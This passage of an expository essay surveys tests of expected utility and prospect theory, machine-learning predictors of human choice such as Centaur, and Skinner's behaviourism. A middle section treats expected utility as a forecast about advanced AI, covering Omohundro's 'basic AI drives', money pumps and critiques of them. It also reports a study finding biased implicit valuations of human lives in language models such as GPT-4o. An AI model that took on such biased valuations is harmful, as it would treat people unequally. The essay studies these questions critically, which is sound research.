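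These changes add parameters, the numbers that a researcher adjusts to fit the data. A simple version of expected utility theory, with u(x) = x^α, has one. The version of prospect theory that Fudenberg and colleagues used has four: one for the curve of v for gains, one for its curve for losses, and two, δ and γ, for the weights. When δ and γ both equal 1, w(p) = p and prospect theory reduces to expected utility theory, calculated over gains and losses. Prospect theory can therefore never fit a given set of choices worse than this version of expected utility theory. But the extra parameters may fit chance patterns in those choices, in which case prospect theory will predict new choices less accurately.

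### Fit, parsimony and noise

Some people who choose A and D may have made a mistake, but random mistakes would not explain why experimenters usually find A and D much more often than B and C. Suppose everyone obeys expected utility theory but picks the wrong lottery one time in five. Someone who prefers A and C will then choose A and D with a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, and B and C with the same probability. The same is true of someone who prefers B and D, so the two combinations that the theory rules out would be equally common.

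Formal tests of the rival theories had usually counted the answers consistent with each theory and ignored patterns like this in the rest. In *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, Camerer and Harless (1994) developed a statistical method that uses these patterns and applied it to several thousand choices from 23 sets of data. They found no single best theory, so they listed the theories that gain the most fit for the least loss of parsimony. The list contains expected value (the average payoff, with no utility function), expected utility theory, prospect theory, and mixed fanning, in which people's caution varies with how good the available lotteries are.

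They also found that the ranking depends heavily on the gambles. Expected utility theory fits better when both gambles in a pair offer the same prizes with different probabilities. It fits poorly when one gamble includes a prize that the other lacks, as in both of Allais's choices. Critics and defenders of the theory can therefore favour their own side by choosing which gambles to test.

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave 80 people the same 100 choices on two occasions. They fitted 11 formulas to each person's choices, as Harrison and Rutström (2009) describe in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*. For many participants, Hey and Orme could not establish that several of the more general theories were better than expected utility theory.

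Repeating the questions matters because a theory that predicts one answer to each question can't be right both times about someone who changes her answer. Researchers have to add an account of her errors, and which theory fits best may depend on the account they choose. Hey (1999) points out in *Comparing Theories* that the two 1994 papers treated errors very differently, although both sought the best balance between accuracy and parsimony.

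In the same year, Harrison went further in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists* (1994), calling the experimental evidence against the theory "either uninformative or unconvincing". He argued that experiments modified to answer his criticisms tended to support the theory. He and Rutström later tried a less partisan approach, which allows expected utility theory and prospect theory to both be true of the same population and uses the data to estimate how much weight each deserves.

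### Ten thousand choice problems

All these researchers had fairly few gambles with which to choose between theories. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set.

They then used neural networks, which can learn almost any function from enough examples, to find the best possible version of each theory. For expected utility theory, they kept the rule of weighting each outcome's utility by its probability but let a network learn the utility function. For prospect theory, another network also learned the probability weights. They compared these with a network that could use all the information about both gambles in any way. On pairs that the models had not seen, each model predicted the majority's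 choice this often:

| Model | What it can learn | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | Any utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Any utility function and any probability weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility functions, two sets of weights, and when to use each | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |

Prospect theory was less than one percentage point more accurate than expected utility theory. None of 21 other well-known theories did better than prospect theory. The unconstrained network was another two and a half points more accurate, but it still mispredicted the majority choice 15% of the time. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, since a few participants can determine the majority choice when the group is almost evenly split.

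The network's largest gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble in the pair, which neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory allows. Peterson and colleagues found that prospect theory did worst on two main kinds of problem: those where every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, and those that set a likely loss against great uncertainty. This led them to the mixture model, which combines familiar utility functions and probability weights. One utility function shows loss aversion and the other treats gains and losses alike. One set of weights exaggerates small probabilities and the other leaves probabilities roughly as they are.

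The amount of data also affected the ranking. With as few problems as earlier researchers had, theories devised by people usually predicted better than the neural networks, and cumulative prospect theory predicted better than original prospect theory. With the full data, both results reversed.

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes using a program to search much the same data for short formulas. The program found both expected utility theory and prospect theory. The prospect theory formula correctly predicted the majority's choice in 82.4% of cases, slightly more than Peterson and colleagues' version, but had a complexity score of 30, against 14 for expected utility. Someone who only needs to know which gamble most people will choose may not find one more correct prediction in a hundred worth a formula twice as long.

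### The share of predictable behaviour that a theory captures

It is hard to say whether 81% is a good score without knowing how well any theory could do. Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan therefore proposed a measure they call completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

A theory scores 0% if it predicts no better than the naive rule, and 100% if nobody could predict better from the same information.

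We can adapt one of their examples. A bank offers loans that may have a low interest rate, a long term, both or neither. Its economist predicts that each attraction will persuade half the customers:

| Loan | Predicted to accept | Actually accept in town 1 | Actually accept in town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attraction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Long term only | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Low rate only | 50% | 50% | 90% |
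| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

We measure a prediction's error by counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0, then squaring the difference from the prediction. A prediction of 50% always has an error of 0.25. The predictions of 0% and 100% are always right, so their error is 0. If the four loans are equally common, the economist's average error is 0.125 in both towns. A naive rule that predicts 50% for everyone has an error of 0.25.

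In town 1, nobody who knows only the loan terms can predict better than the economist, so her model is 100% complete. In town 2, predicting 10% for the long term and 90% for the low rate would have reduced her error to 0.045. Her model's completeness there is (0.25 − 0.125) / (0.25 − 0.045), or about 61%. Her error is the same in both towns, but a better theory would reduce it only in town 2.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 answers from the 179 students in Zurich, who had stated the certain sum they valued as much as each of 50 gambles. The naive rule predicted that each answer would equal the gamble's average payoff. To estimate the lowest achievable error, they predicted each answer using the average of other students' answers for the same gamble. The average squared error was 103.81 for the naive rule, 68.43 for prospect theory and 65.58 for the average of other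 students' answers. Prospect theory was therefore 92% complete, and another formula that used only the prizes and probabilities could hardly improve on it.

The later version of Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues' paper gives no score for expected utility theory. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier version, gave it only 11%. That figure is unreliable, because they compared each gamble's expected utility with the students' answers without first converting the utility back into money. But in the later version they report that prospect theory scores about the same when a risk-averse form of expected utility theory replaces the average payoff as the naive rule. This could not happen if expected utility theory had come close to the lowest achievable error.

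They also used the cognitive hierarchy model to predict how people play unfamiliar games in which each player has three options. In this model, some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and more sophisticated players reply to a mixture of the less sophisticated ones. The model was 68% complete for two sets of games. It was 97% complete for a third set, in which one option was by far the best reply to random play. A theory's completeness score can therefore vary widely with the problems on which it is tested.

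The standard prediction of rational-agent theory for games is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games with two options per player. They measured each model's completeness, meaning how close it came to the best achievable predictions, which they estimated with a neural network. Nash equilibrium was 22% complete. A model in which players dislike risk, assume their opponent chooses at random and make errors was 82% complete. Letting the players' depth of reasoning and error rates vary with the game raised completeness to 97%.

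These participants received no feedback between games, whereas professional penalty takers have had years of practice at one game, so the low score for Nash equilibrium is consistent with the much better results from the professionals. The low score shows that a forecaster should not assume equilibrium when people play a game for the first time.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) criticises completeness for scoring only the best-fitting version of a theory. Prospect theory may predict the students' answers well with δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, but badly with most other parameter values. The paper proposes a measure that takes account of every version, weighted by its probability. This would penalise a theory that fits well only because it allows nearly anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang address the same problem by measuring a theory's average error on invented data sets.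 The error is low if the theory can fit almost any data.

### From the average person to a single person

A model can predict every majority correctly and still be wrong about many individuals. If 60% of people choose the first gamble in every pair, a model that always predicts the first gamble matches the majority choice in every pair but only 60% of individual choices. The percentages for Peterson and colleagues' models refer to majority choices.

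The model gives every student in the Zurich data the same prediction for the same gamble, but the students disagreed with one another, so even the lowest achievable error in predicting individual answers is large, at 65.58. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles and fitted prospect theory separately to each group. Its error on the other gambles fell to 57.14, and the lowest achievable error fell to 55.45. Sorting the students thus reduced the lowest achievable error by about 10, while a perfect formula for the average student would have improved on prospect theory by less than 3.

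Peterson and colleagues also adjusted their mixture model to individual participants. On the participants' choices not used to adjust it, the model's average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory. The mixture model was therefore somewhat better at predicting individuals' choices, as well as better at predicting the average across people.

It is less clear whether the independence axiom is the main problem for individuals. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) asked people to divide a budget among three securities in each of 50 rounds. Each security paid out in one of three equally likely events. The researchers used an index like Afriat's to score each participant's consistency with some utility function, with one that also respects dominance, and with expected utility theory. Respecting dominance means never choosing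 a gamble when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some. Because the securities were equally likely to pay, a participant violated dominance by buying more of an expensive one than of a cheaper one.

At a threshold of 0.95, 63.1% of participants passed the first test, 28.0% the second and 16.1% the third. So 72% failed before independence was tested, and only another 12% failed because of the additional requirements of expected utility theory. For 85.1% of participants, departures from consistency and dominance were larger than the further departures from expected utility theory.

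Expected utility theory describes few of these participants accurately, but most of its rivals, including cumulative prospect theory, relax only the independence assumption and keep the assumptions that account for more of the inaccuracy. The task may have caused some of the participants' errors, because choosing a point on a three-dimensional graph is harder than picking one of two gambles. A theory of such errors might improve predictions more than another replacement for independence would.

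### Centaur

All the models so far apply to a narrow class of problems. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model, Centaur, that predicts behaviour in any experiment a researcher can describe in words.

The researchers transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta that had already been trained on vast amounts of text. They kept its parameters fixed, added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained these to predict the participants' responses.

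Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They measured negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people actually made. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialised psychological models, including prospect theory, 0.56. Centaur therefore gave people's actual choices a geometric average probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

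The comparison was not quite even, because Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model a single set of parameters for everyone, whereas Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices in the session to predict her next one. If she had been cautious so far, Centaur could predict more caution. Part of its advantage may therefore come from using information about the individual, which also helped Fudenberg and colleagues' much simpler model.

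Centaur also did well on some experiments that differed from its training data. In one, participants learn by trial and error which first step tends to lead to a reward. Centaur's training data included a version with spaceships, and the test used magic carpets. It scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a specialised model. On questions about logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, it scored 1.65, compared with 1.92 for Llama.

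Critics dispute how far this ability extends. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicted choices about as well as a specialised model on a task from its training data, but worse on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in that data. In this test, people sort cards by a rule they have to discover, which changes without warning. When Centaur took the test itself, it was less accurate than people and much more likely to keep following an old rule. Predicting a person's next choice from their real earlier choices is easier than producing a whole realistic session, because the real choices correct the model at every step.

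Another worry is that Centaur may hardly use the task description. If someone has pressed the left button nine times out of ten, a model can do well by predicting the left button again, whatever the experiment is about. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) sets out this "shortcut hypothesis", which comes from work by Xie and Zhu. The strongest form of the hypothesis is that a person's past choices contain all the available information about her next one, so the instructions, the options on the screen and the results of earlier choices add nothing. According to the paper, earlier studies had tested only this strong form, and only in part. The paper proposes separating the four kinds of information so that researchers can alter each one on its own.

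Other critics accept the forecasts but deny that they amount to a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a "model of behavior *sans* cognition", because it proposes no mental mechanisms and could probably learn any data with enough statistical regularity.

Skinner, who wanted to predict behaviour without appealing to inner states, might not have counted this as a fault. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether behaviour that matches people's is evidence of the same mechanisms. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur performs only one task, continuing a story about someone in an experiment, whereas people sort cards in one experiment and choose between gambles in another. The paper grants that Centaur may get better at continuing such stories.

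### Whether better forecasts replace a theory

By Friedman's standard, a model that predicts better should replace one that predicts worse, even if nobody understands how the better model works. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to forecast choices like those in the training data. Expected utility theory is not the best available predictor of choices between gambles, and Nash equilibrium poorly predicts how people play new games.

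But researchers have also used opaque models to find out what their theories lack. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) describes a small neural network that predicted the share of people choosing each gamble considerably better than expected utility theory did. The network was meant to help generate new anomalies, which are choices that contradict the theory, as Allais's did. Peterson and colleagues' mixture model came from a similar comparison. It is intelligible and predicts nearly as well as the unconstrained network.

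Binz and colleagues also used Centaur in this way to study an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that also penalises extra parameters, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. When they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, the misfit fell to 71.7, and they no longer needed Centaur to predict these choices.

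In such cases, comparing a theory with the opaque model shows how much the theory is missing, and a better theory later predicts about as well as the model. This may not always happen. If people's choices depend on a great many small influences, the best forecasts may come from a model that nobody can summarise, and a simple theory will remain an approximation with a known error.

Hausman's objection about untested circumstances applies to opaque models too. An economist who has only seen how customers respond when firms raise prices may want to predict the effect of a sales tax. As Fudenberg and colleagues point out, she has to make an untested assumption about how customers will respond to the tax, whether or not she uses a theory.

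## Expected utility as a prediction about advanced AI

Some AI researchers have used expected utility theory to forecast the behaviour of agents that nobody had yet built. An economist who forecasts how customers will respond to a new tax, by contrast, has already seen those customers respond to prices. The AI researchers knew that people violate the theory's axioms, but they argued that a sufficiently capable machine would not.

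### The argument from sure losses

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the argument in 2008, in a talk published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). He calls a system exploited if it loses resources and gets nothing in return that it values. The argument has three steps:

1. Any agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.
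2. Highly capable AI systems will not accept such trades, because their developers or the systems themselves will remove the weakness.
3. These systems will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximised expected utility.

The conclusion is another "as if" claim, and the reasoning resembles Friedman's argument about competition between firms.

Omohundro treats the first step as part of the expected utility theorem. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns which preferences a utility function can represent, and does not involve losses. Theorists need a money pump for each axiom to establish the first step. *AI prediction case study 5 Omohundro's AI drives* objects to the later steps because, even if non-maximisers are exploitable, it does not directly follow that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser.

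### A money pump from Allais's lotteries

The simplest money pump exploits an agent with circular preferences. A pump against an agent that violates the independence axiom is less obvious, but we can build one from Allais's lotteries. Suppose an AI agent prefers £1 million for certain to a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million. Like many people, it also prefers a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million.

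A trader is about to draw a number from 1 to 100. The agent holds a ticket that pays £1 million if the number is 11 or lower. The trader offers to replace it, for £1, with a ticket that pays £5 million if the number is 10 or lower. The agent prefers the new ticket, so it pays the £1.

The trader then draws the number, but reveals only whether it is 11 or lower. If it is higher, both tickets are worthless. If it is 11 or lower, the agent now has a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million and would rather have £1 million for certain. The trader offers the old ticket back for another £1, and the agent accepts.

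| Number drawn | If the agent keeps its first ticket | If it makes the trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | £1,000,000 | £999,998 |
| 12 to 100 | £0 | −£1 |

The trades leave the agent worse off whatever the number. An expected utility maximiser would have refused the first trade. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, an agent that prefers the certain £1m must have u(£1m) > 10/11 × u(£5m). Multiplying both sides by 0.11 gives 0.11 × u(£1m) > 0.10 × u(£5m), so a maximiser prefers the ticket it already has.

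An agent that looks ahead can escape this pump too. It can refuse to start because it foresees that it will swap back, or it can resolve to keep the second ticket whatever the trader reveals. A convincing money pump therefore has to work on an agent that knows in advance what trades it will face.

### Axioms without a convincing pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* defends pumps of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but does not find an equally compelling one for continuity. An AI might consider a nuclear accident so bad that it would always pay a penny to remove any risk of one, even a risk of one in a trillion. This preference violates continuity and may seem excessive, but the AI gets what it pays for each time, so it suffers no sure loss.

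*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) criticises the argument more broadly. AI safety researchers had often written that certain theorems prove that agents risk choosing a strategy worse than another available one unless they can be represented as expected utility maximisers. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist. Savage's theorem and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem are not about losses. Money pump arguments are about losses, but Thornley points out that they depend on substantive assumptions, one of which is probably false.

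The completeness axiom shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose an AI that runs a charity can't compare saving 10 lives with teaching 100 people to read, or with teaching 99, so it has no preference in either case. But it does prefer teaching 100 people to teaching 99. No utility function represents these preferences, because if saving 10 lives had the same utility as each of the other two options, the AI would have to be indifferent between teaching 100 people and teaching 99.

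A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering the AI the 10 lives in exchange for the 100 readers, and then 99 readers in exchange for the 10 lives. The AI has no preference against either swap. But it can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It then refuses the second swap, because 99 readers is worse than 100, and keeps the 10 lives, which it does not consider worse than the original 100 readers. The money pump works only on an agent that ignores its past choices, and a capable agent has no obvious reason to ignore them.

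At the start, the AI would have been just as willing to keep the project of teaching 100 people, so we could not have used expected utility theory to predict which project it would end up with. Someone who saw only the refusal, though, might conclude that the AI ranks saving 10 lives above teaching 99 people.

### Whether a capable system would avoid every loss

The second step of the argument assumes that avoiding money pumps is worth the effort. An agent with exploitable preferences loses nothing unless somebody knows about them and can offer the right trades. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still lose money to a fraudster, or to an investor who understands the stock market better. An agent's developers may therefore gain more by teaching it about the stock market than by removing its last inconsistencies. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote,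 which can produce the same kind of cycle as the family's vote about its holiday.

Perfect consistency also takes a lot of computation. An agent that describes the world by 300 yes-or-no facts has to allow for 2³⁰⁰ possible states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It could compute less by using a cruder description or by maximising only approximately. But agents that fall slightly short of maximising can behave very differently from perfect maximisers, as in the 100-round game.

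An AI that designs its own successor may even have a reason to preserve a cycle in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It could make the successor consistent by having it prefer A to C. But the successor would pay to replace C with A, which the original AI would regard as paying for a worse outcome.

A more modest forecast survives these objections. Developers and competitors will probably push AI systems towards consistency where inconsistency causes losses, as it would for a system that constantly trades with strangers. They have much less reason to remove inconsistencies that nobody will exploit.

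### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that the charge of being unfalsifiable applies to machines too. Even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function, so predicting that an AI will maximise expected utility does not by itself rule out any behaviour.

To forecast what an AI will do, we have to narrow down what it might care about. If it wants to have as much money as possible at the end of the year, we can predict that it will not pay to swap a ticket and then pay to swap it back. But we can't learn from money pumps whether it wants money. We would have to learn that from how its developers train it or how it behaves, and most of the forecast would then come from this knowledge rather than from the axioms.

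### The request for advance predictions

In a written conversation in 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, debated with Yudkowsky how much evidence there is for expected utility theory. Ngo asked whether the theory's predictive successes in economics were important evidence. Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, because humans had gone to the moon even though evolution had shaped them to survive on the savanna. He thought human abilities had extended so far because the pattern underlying them, choosing actions for their likely results, is very simple.

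Ngo said he was asking about successful predictions that people had made using the theory. Yudkowsky answered that these are rare, because people have usually already made the same predictions by common sense. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. He said this prediction impresses nobody, although people could have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills instead. In the same way, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, think some outcomes are more likely than others, and combine these preferences and beliefs when they act.

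He also predicted that a large neural network trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will attach weights to outcomes and to possible futures. It would then roughly multiply these weights to decide how to split its limited resources between competing plans.

Ngo was not satisfied, because he expected a deep theory to be useful in surprising places, as probability theory is through the central limit theorem. Yudkowsky asked whether he could then count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for the theory, though he thought that would be too easy. He noted that natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general optimisation we have. Ngo thought this made it even more worrying that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about either. Yudkowsky said he would be far more confident if he had a theory like thermodynamics, but that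 people still have to reason from the evidence they have.

The moon landings are good evidence that planning skills can extend to problems unlike those that produced the skills, but they are weaker evidence for expected utility theory. Humans reached the moon even though many people violate the independence axiom, so an agent can accomplish a great deal without satisfying all of the theory's axioms.

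Yudkowsky later objected that Ngo was judging the theory by the wrong standard. He argued that when someone uses calculus to describe the planets, people ask how we know that the planets fit the equations, and don't first require a bold prediction from calculus. Ngo replied that it is clear how to apply calculus, but that someone could also apply fluid dynamics to the economy on the grounds that money "flows". He wanted advance predictions as a way to tell a usable theory from a suggestive metaphor.

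### A prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, another researcher who studies the theory of agents, responded with a prediction that he had not checked against data. Bacteria can often turn one chemical, A, into another, B, and back again. He predicted that if this round trip uses up energy, the cell will suppress one of the two reactions. More generally, he predicted that biologists should be able to assign a value to every chemical in the cell, including those that carry energy, such that the cell suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it produces.

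To see what this rules out, suppose that turning A into B takes one unit of energy and turning B back releases none. If the cell runs both reactions, neither can lose value:

- value of A + value of energy ≤ value of B
- value of B ≤ value of A

Together these imply that energy has zero or negative value. A cell that needs energy but keeps running both reactions wastes energy and ends up where it started, much as the victim of a money pump loses money. Wentworth extended the idea to uncertainty by predicting that the value of stored resources such as fat should be a weighted average of their values in the environments the organism might face next.

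Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, biologists had probably found something useful the organism was doing that they did not yet understand. A critic objected that no result could then refute the theory. Wentworth replied that this explanation was itself a prediction, and that if biologists investigated the anomaly and found nothing new, this would count heavily against the theory. Another participant compared him to a physicist who sees an engine that seems to exceed Carnot's limit and looks for a hidden source of energy.

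The physicist is entitled to do that because thermodynamics has passed many tests. Wentworth's reply is reasonable too, but a determined biologist can find a possible benefit in almost any waste. Cells sometimes burn energy to hold a chemical at a steady level or to respond quickly, as Wentworth acknowledged. He thought such exceptions would be common in signalling networks but mostly unimportant in metabolism. For the test to be strict, biologists would have to agree beforehand which benefits count.

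### Realism about rationality

Ngo had described the underlying disagreement in a September 2018 essay on what he called "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality* quotes his definition of it as the mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as important to biology, but biologists can't write a simple equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings.

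A realist in this sense expects to find a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, and regards contradictory preferences as a serious defect even in an agent that nobody can exploit. Ngo was sceptical of this view. He thought an agent much more intelligent than us might still be a jumble of parts, as people are, and that the terms "beliefs" and "goals" might describe it only crudely.

Some researchers he seemed to be describing answered that their work did not depend on realism. They said that the theory of evolution explains a great deal even though fitness is hard to define precisely, and that they would be happy with a theory of agency that explained as much. Shah thought precision mattered more than they allowed, because it is very hard to build several further layers of theory or engineering on an imprecise foundation.

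Ngo has since changed his mind. In a comment on *Agent foundations* by Altair (2025), apparently from September or October 2025, he wrote that he now endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, though he said he would have to reread his essay to know exactly how close. He added that we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

Ngo still doubts that expected utility theory is the right theory of agency. In other writing he considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who both want cake and agree to merge into one. If the merged agent maximises a weighted average of their utilities, it may give all the cake to whichever of them is easier to supply. Alice and Bob might think it fairer to toss a coin. But an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of the fixed outcomes, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs. Ngo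 takes such cases as a hint that the theory is missing something about how agents combine.

### Preferences that language models state

Altair wrote that he could not experiment on powerful agents because none existed. One commenter replied that a theory of agency should apply to people and to current AI models, and that experiments on current models are cheap.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran such experiments on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

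They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one question to the next around a mean μₓ, with variance σₓ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

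This description fitted the answers of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that answered at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

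The results may depend on how researchers ask the questions. If a model may answer only "A" or "B", it can't answer that the two outcomes are incomparable, so the format partly imposes completeness. If a model always picks the option listed first, averaging over both orders gives each option a probability of 50%, and the researchers record indifference although the answer depends entirely on the order. Averaging over the order also doesn't correct for the effects of wording. From many comparisons, Mazeika and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But they note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

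One finding by Mazeika and colleagues even fits badly with the argument from sure losses. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, and found that larger models increasingly followed a hyperbolic discount curve. On this curve, a sum delayed by t months is worth its amount divided by (1 + kt). If k is 0.1, $1,150 in two months is worth $958 today, so the model takes $1,000 now. If both payments are postponed by a year, the $1,000 is worth $455 and the $1,150 is worth $479, so the model prefers the larger sum. An agent that kept to this curve would switch its preference back to the $1,000 as the year passed, and a trader could charge it for switching each way. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that the curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. They did not follow any model through a year to see whether it reversed its choice.

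These tests date from early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a more systematic approach that would work on any model. Researchers would give the model artificial choice problems and check its answers against theorems such as Afriat's, which covers choices between baskets of goods. Nobody would have to judge which answers are right, because the checks only test whether the answers are consistent with one another. A later version, *Revealed Rationality (2026)*, adds that most earlier studies only documented whether a model had particular rational properties. If a model's answers satisfy all of a theorem's axioms, researchers also know that some well-defined objective fits those answers.

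Andrews also suggests penalising inconsistent answers during training. If developers did this, later models might satisfy the axioms because of that training. This would fit the prediction that developers will make AI systems consistent, but it would not show that capable systems become consistent without being trained to.

All these tests score short answers to separate questions. A language model could do well by imitating the answers of a consistent person, just as the shopper who always spends half her money on apples passes GARP out of habit. Omohundro's forecast is about what a system does with its resources over time. To test it, researchers would have to give an AI agent a long task in which getting one thing really meant giving up another, record these trade-offs, and check whether a utility function estimated from the first week predicted the agent's choices in the last week.

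## What Skinner's behaviourism achieved and why it lost its place

In the laboratory, Skinner could often predict and control what a single animal would do over hours or weeks. This success led him and many other psychologists to expect that the same principles would explain most of what people do, including talking.

### Orderly behaviour and practical uses

For *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Ferster and Skinner recorded about 70,000 hours of behaviour, during which their animals, mostly pigeons, made roughly a quarter of a billion responses. Each schedule produced its own pattern in one bird after another. In 1956 Skinner had published similar records from a pigeon, a rat and a monkey, and remarked that it did not matter which was which. He accepted that the three species differ greatly in what they can sense and do, but found the patterns remarkably alike once he had allowed for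 those differences.

Shaping means reinforcing closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour, as Skinner did when he raised the line the pigeon's head had to reach. It also worked outside the laboratory, where two of his former students, Keller and Marian Breland, built a business on it. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they report that they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales, for zoos, department stores and television commercials.

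Clinicians adopted the same methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits behaviourism with behaviour therapy, techniques for managing the behaviour of autistic children, and token economies, in which patients with chronic schizophrenia earn tokens to exchange for goods or privileges. Drug clinics still use a related treatment. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues published a trial with 40 people dependent on cocaine, all of whom received counselling. Half could also earn vouchers for urine samples that showed no cocaine, and the value of the vouchers rose with each consecutive clean sample. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24-week programme, compared with 40% of the others.

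This is good evidence that the treatment works but weak evidence for Skinner's explanation of it, because an expected utility theorist would also predict that more people will stay off cocaine if somebody pays them to.

### Learning without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze of 14 junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day, a second never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day onwards. Until then the third group had taken far more wrong turnings than the first. The day after they first found food, they made about as few errors as the first group, or slightly fewer. They had apparently already learned much of the layout, but had had little reason to take the shortest way through.

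Tolman called this latent learning. It is awkward for Skinner because he measured learning by changes in how often an animal does something, and these rats had learned something their behaviour did not yet show.

The rats without food also improved somewhat, so something else may have reinforced them, perhaps being lifted out of the maze at the end. The experiment therefore does not prove that learning needs no reinforcement. Many textbooks say it does, which *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, lists among their persistent errors.

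But a theorist who can always suggest another reinforcer is no longer predicting anything. The linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) raised this problem in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*. He describes rats that learned to choose one arm of a maze when their only reward was a second maze to run through, and monkeys that learned to tell objects apart for a 30-second look out of a window. Some psychologists held that rewards work by reducing a drive such as hunger, and they could explain these results by adding a drive to explore. Chomsky objected that the only evidence for the added drive was the learning it was supposed to explain.

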